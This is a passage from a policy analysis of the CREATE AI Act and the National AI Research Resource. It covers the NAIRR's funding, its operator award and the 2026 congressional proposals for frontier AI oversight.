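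The task force's draft law called for increased scrutiny according to the value or type of resources an applicant requested. The bill lacks that clause, but it allows stricter security requirements and access controls where security risks are greater. NSF could use that power to build something like tiered access, but it would not have to, and the bill does not mention the size of a training run.

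The largest difference from the 2023 plan is that the bill authorises no money. Its funding section is a single sentence allowing the NAIRR to accept donations of cash, services and property from the private sector. The operator could also charge fees, as long as it kept a free tier. The office at NSF would need at least three full-time staff, whereas the task force had wanted eight to ten. Passing the bill would give the NAIRR a legal basis that a president could not revoke, but Congress would still have to fund it every year.

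On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. Obernolte argued that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee described his substitute text as making conforming and technical changes, so the safety provisions probably survived. The committee also adopted an amendment to make the NAIRR's resources work together. LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists the committee vote as the latest action on the bill.

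### Support from industry and safety advocates

The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the engineers' association IEEE-USA, the nonprofit SeedAI and the trade association Information Technology Industry Council among the bill's supporters. Anthropic, which describes itself as an AI safety company, joined the pilot, and its co-founder Jack Clark said it would play a "critical role" in developing trustworthy AI.

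Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group, endorsed the 2025 bill when it was introduced. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the bill would speed up innovation, strengthen the workforce and give more Americans a part in developing AI (MacKenzie, *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*). Li and Etchemendy had made the same arguments in 2020. Carson did not mention the audits or the share of compute for safety research, the parts of the bill that would most directly serve oversight.

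Safety advocates had little reason to object to the bill. It would add some safety research and impose no burden on the largest developers, and it would not pay for a machine large enough to train a frontier model. The sharper disagreement was over a wider package Obernolte was preparing at the same time.

### What survived the revocation

Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in Counsel Stack's copy of the U.S. Code. A second order later that month directed White House advisers to review all regulations, policies and other actions agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department had proposed detailed rules for cloud providers in January 2024 and for models and computing clusters that September, but had finalised neither set by the time Biden left office.

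The order's reporting duties were more vulnerable than the pilot. They compelled companies to do something they might not have done otherwise, and Commerce had acted on the president's instruction. The pilot could continue without the order that had started it because NSF has its own authority to fund research computing, the machines already existed and the companies had joined voluntarily. It also fitted the new administration's interest in American AI leadership, as it had fitted Biden's.

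In September 2025 NSF published *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which invited bids for a permanent operator. Full proposals were due on 4 February 2026, a few weeks after the pilot's original end date. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts the award at $35 million over five years. Dan Stanzione, who had served on the task force, runs the Texas centre.

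Government Executive (2026) described the NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. The operations centre will run a single website for applicants, connect the machines and datasets, and train and support users. This is close to the operating entity in the 2023 plan, at a fraction of the cost:

| | Task force plan, 2023 | NAIRR in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's budget | $60 million a year | $7 million a year |
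| Money for resource providers | $375 million a year | None in the operator's award |
| People served | 150,000 users at full operation | About 900 research teams and educators since 2024 |

The operator's annual budget is less than half of the $15 million that the task force had set aside for training and user support alone. The operator also cannot use the award to buy machines or pay for research, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

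The gap in users is somewhat smaller than it appears, because the plan's figure is for individuals and the pilot's is for teams and teachers. If each team or teacher represents ten people, the pilot has reached 9,000 people, or 6 percent of the planned number. NSF reports over 800 research projects and "thousands of innovators and students", which is consistent with that guess.

Most government spending on public compute also falls outside the award. In August 2026 NSF announced a separate $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs, which will coordinate with the NAIRR. Together with the operator's award, the total is $135 million, about 5 percent of the task force's $2.65 billion, though the periods differ. Neither sum includes the companies' donations or NSF's new Texas supercomputer, Horizon, which Bates expected to have a hundred times the AI computing capability of the agency's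 previous largest system. A full comparison would need to include the value of the time NAIRR users get on these machines. The task force's plan would also have counted some existing facilities as resource providers, but the task force asked for new money on a scale that Congress has not supplied.

Safety research remains part of the permanent programme but is less prominent. The NAIRR's stated goals are to speed up AI-related discovery, train the workforce, increase the use of public and private resources, and advance AI "interpretability, security and trust". Bruch reports that the centre's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, said its work was aligned with the Genesis Mission, the White House programme to accelerate science with AI.

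### Oversight returns to Congress

The federal government regained interest in frontier AI in 2026. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. A new executive order then set up federal reviews of new frontier models. The reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), whereas the 2023 reports were compulsory.

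On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Like Biden's order, it covered both public compute and oversight. It would have established the NAIRR in law, along with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to NIST's AI Safety Institute. It would also have required leading developers to publish safety reports before deploying new models, report accidents to the centre, and accept audits by independent bodies licensed by the centre.

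The draft identified these developers by revenue instead of compute. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the cut-off as $500 million. A revenue test avoids the problem that a fixed number of operations gets cheaper every year, and it exempts universities however much compute they use. It therefore could not apply to a dangerous model that an academic team trained on a public machine. Any check on such a project would have to come from the audits and application reviews in the NAIRR provisions.

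Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state AI laws. His objection did not concern public compute, but a NAIRR provision in the package would have had to wait for Congress to settle the dispute over state laws.

The sponsors soon separated access and oversight again. On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains the draft's rules on audits, risk management and incident reports. One of the sponsors says in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the act ties coverage to large spending on AI research and development. The announcement does not mention the NAIRR, which remained in the CREATE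 AI Act, a bill to widen access that Obernolte was also sponsoring.

In September 2026 some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that legislation had stalled. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found more lawmakers willing to regulate AI but no quick route to a law. The NAIRR could continue without new legislation because NSF was already paying for its operator, but the compulsory federal reports that Biden had ordered in 2023 had no similar support to fall back on.
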